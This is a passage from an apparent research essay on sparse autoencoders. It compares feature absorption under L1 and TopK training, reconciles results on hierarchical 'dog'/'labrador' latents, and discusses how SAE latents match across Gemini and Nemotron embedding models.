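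The strengths of the two concepts also matter. Suppose the directions of "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular, and most dogs aren't labradors. The table shows what happens to the "dog" latent in the best two-latent dictionary when the input contains a labrador.

| Strengths of "dog" and "labrador" | L1 penalty, λ = 0.01 | Up to two latents on, no penalty | One latent on, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
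| Both always 1 | Off for every labrador | Can be on for all labradors or for none, with equal loss | Off for every labrador |
| Each varies independently from 0 to 1 | Off for about 9% of labradors | On for every labrador | Off for most labradors |

When both strengths are always 1, the labrador vector can absorb "dog" completely without any reconstruction error, so both solutions score the same on an objective with no penalty. When strengths vary, absorption causes errors on inputs where "labrador" is much stronger than "dog", because the dog latent can't become negative to compensate. This is why Theorem 3 needs its assumption about strengths. With an L1 penalty, a small amount of absorption lowers the total loss even when strengths vary. Tilting the labrador vector by δ reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to δ and adds a reconstruction error roughly proportional to δ³. The best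 tilt at λ = 0.01 is about 0.17.

Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the different treatment of activity, but the standards of proof also differ. Dorrell's condition rules out perfect nesting, and a pair of latents can satisfy it with a single input where the child is on and the parent is off. Peng and colleagues count a parent as recovered if its F1 exceeds some value below 1. A "dog" latent that misses 9% of labradors still has an F1 of at least 0.95, so an SAE with an L1 penalty could satisfy both results.

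The same applies to the hierarchies that Peng and colleagues extracted from their largest Gemini SAE. They found 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". For a pair to count, the parent had to be active on roughly 70% or more of the inputs that activated the child. These pairs are good evidence that broad and narrow latents can coexist, but they don't show that any pair is perfectly nested.

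A direct test would be to train TopK SAEs and SAEs with an L1 penalty on the same activations, with the same average number of active latents, and measure how often each parent is off when its child is on. Peng and colleagues trained only TopK SAEs, and Dorrell tested only SAEs with an L1 penalty.

Such a test might also help explain why Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between random starts with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Without a penalty, the labrador vectors b and b − 0.5a can be equally good, so different runs may learn different ones. An L1 penalty favours one solution, but it includes some absorption. An SAE trained with L1 could therefore be more reproducible but have a less accurate latent for "dog".

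### Embeddings and inner layers

Peng and colleagues didn't test activations from the inner layers of a language model, though they name this as a natural next step. An embedding summarises a whole text and is designed for comparing texts by meaning. An inner layer has a separate activation for each token, and this activation also carries information that later layers use, such as the token's position and what word might come next.

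Some evidence suggests that a linear model fits embeddings better than it fits language models. Zhang and McCoy's sum of filler-role vectors closely fitted every embedding model they tested, but fitted some language models less well. The SAEs were also trained on texts from the datasets used to fine-tune the Nemotron model, whose embeddings may be unusually well organised for those texts.

If the atoms belong to the world that texts describe rather than to one network, different models should share them. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in their largest Gemini SAE had a match in the Nemotron SAE, with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. The matches included latents for trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch, so some very specific concepts appear in both models. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number of matches to about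 27,000, which still left about four-fifths of the latents unmatched. A defender of the theory can attribute those to rare atoms that one SAE hasn't found yet, so the theory is hard to test until someone can say how many atoms there are.
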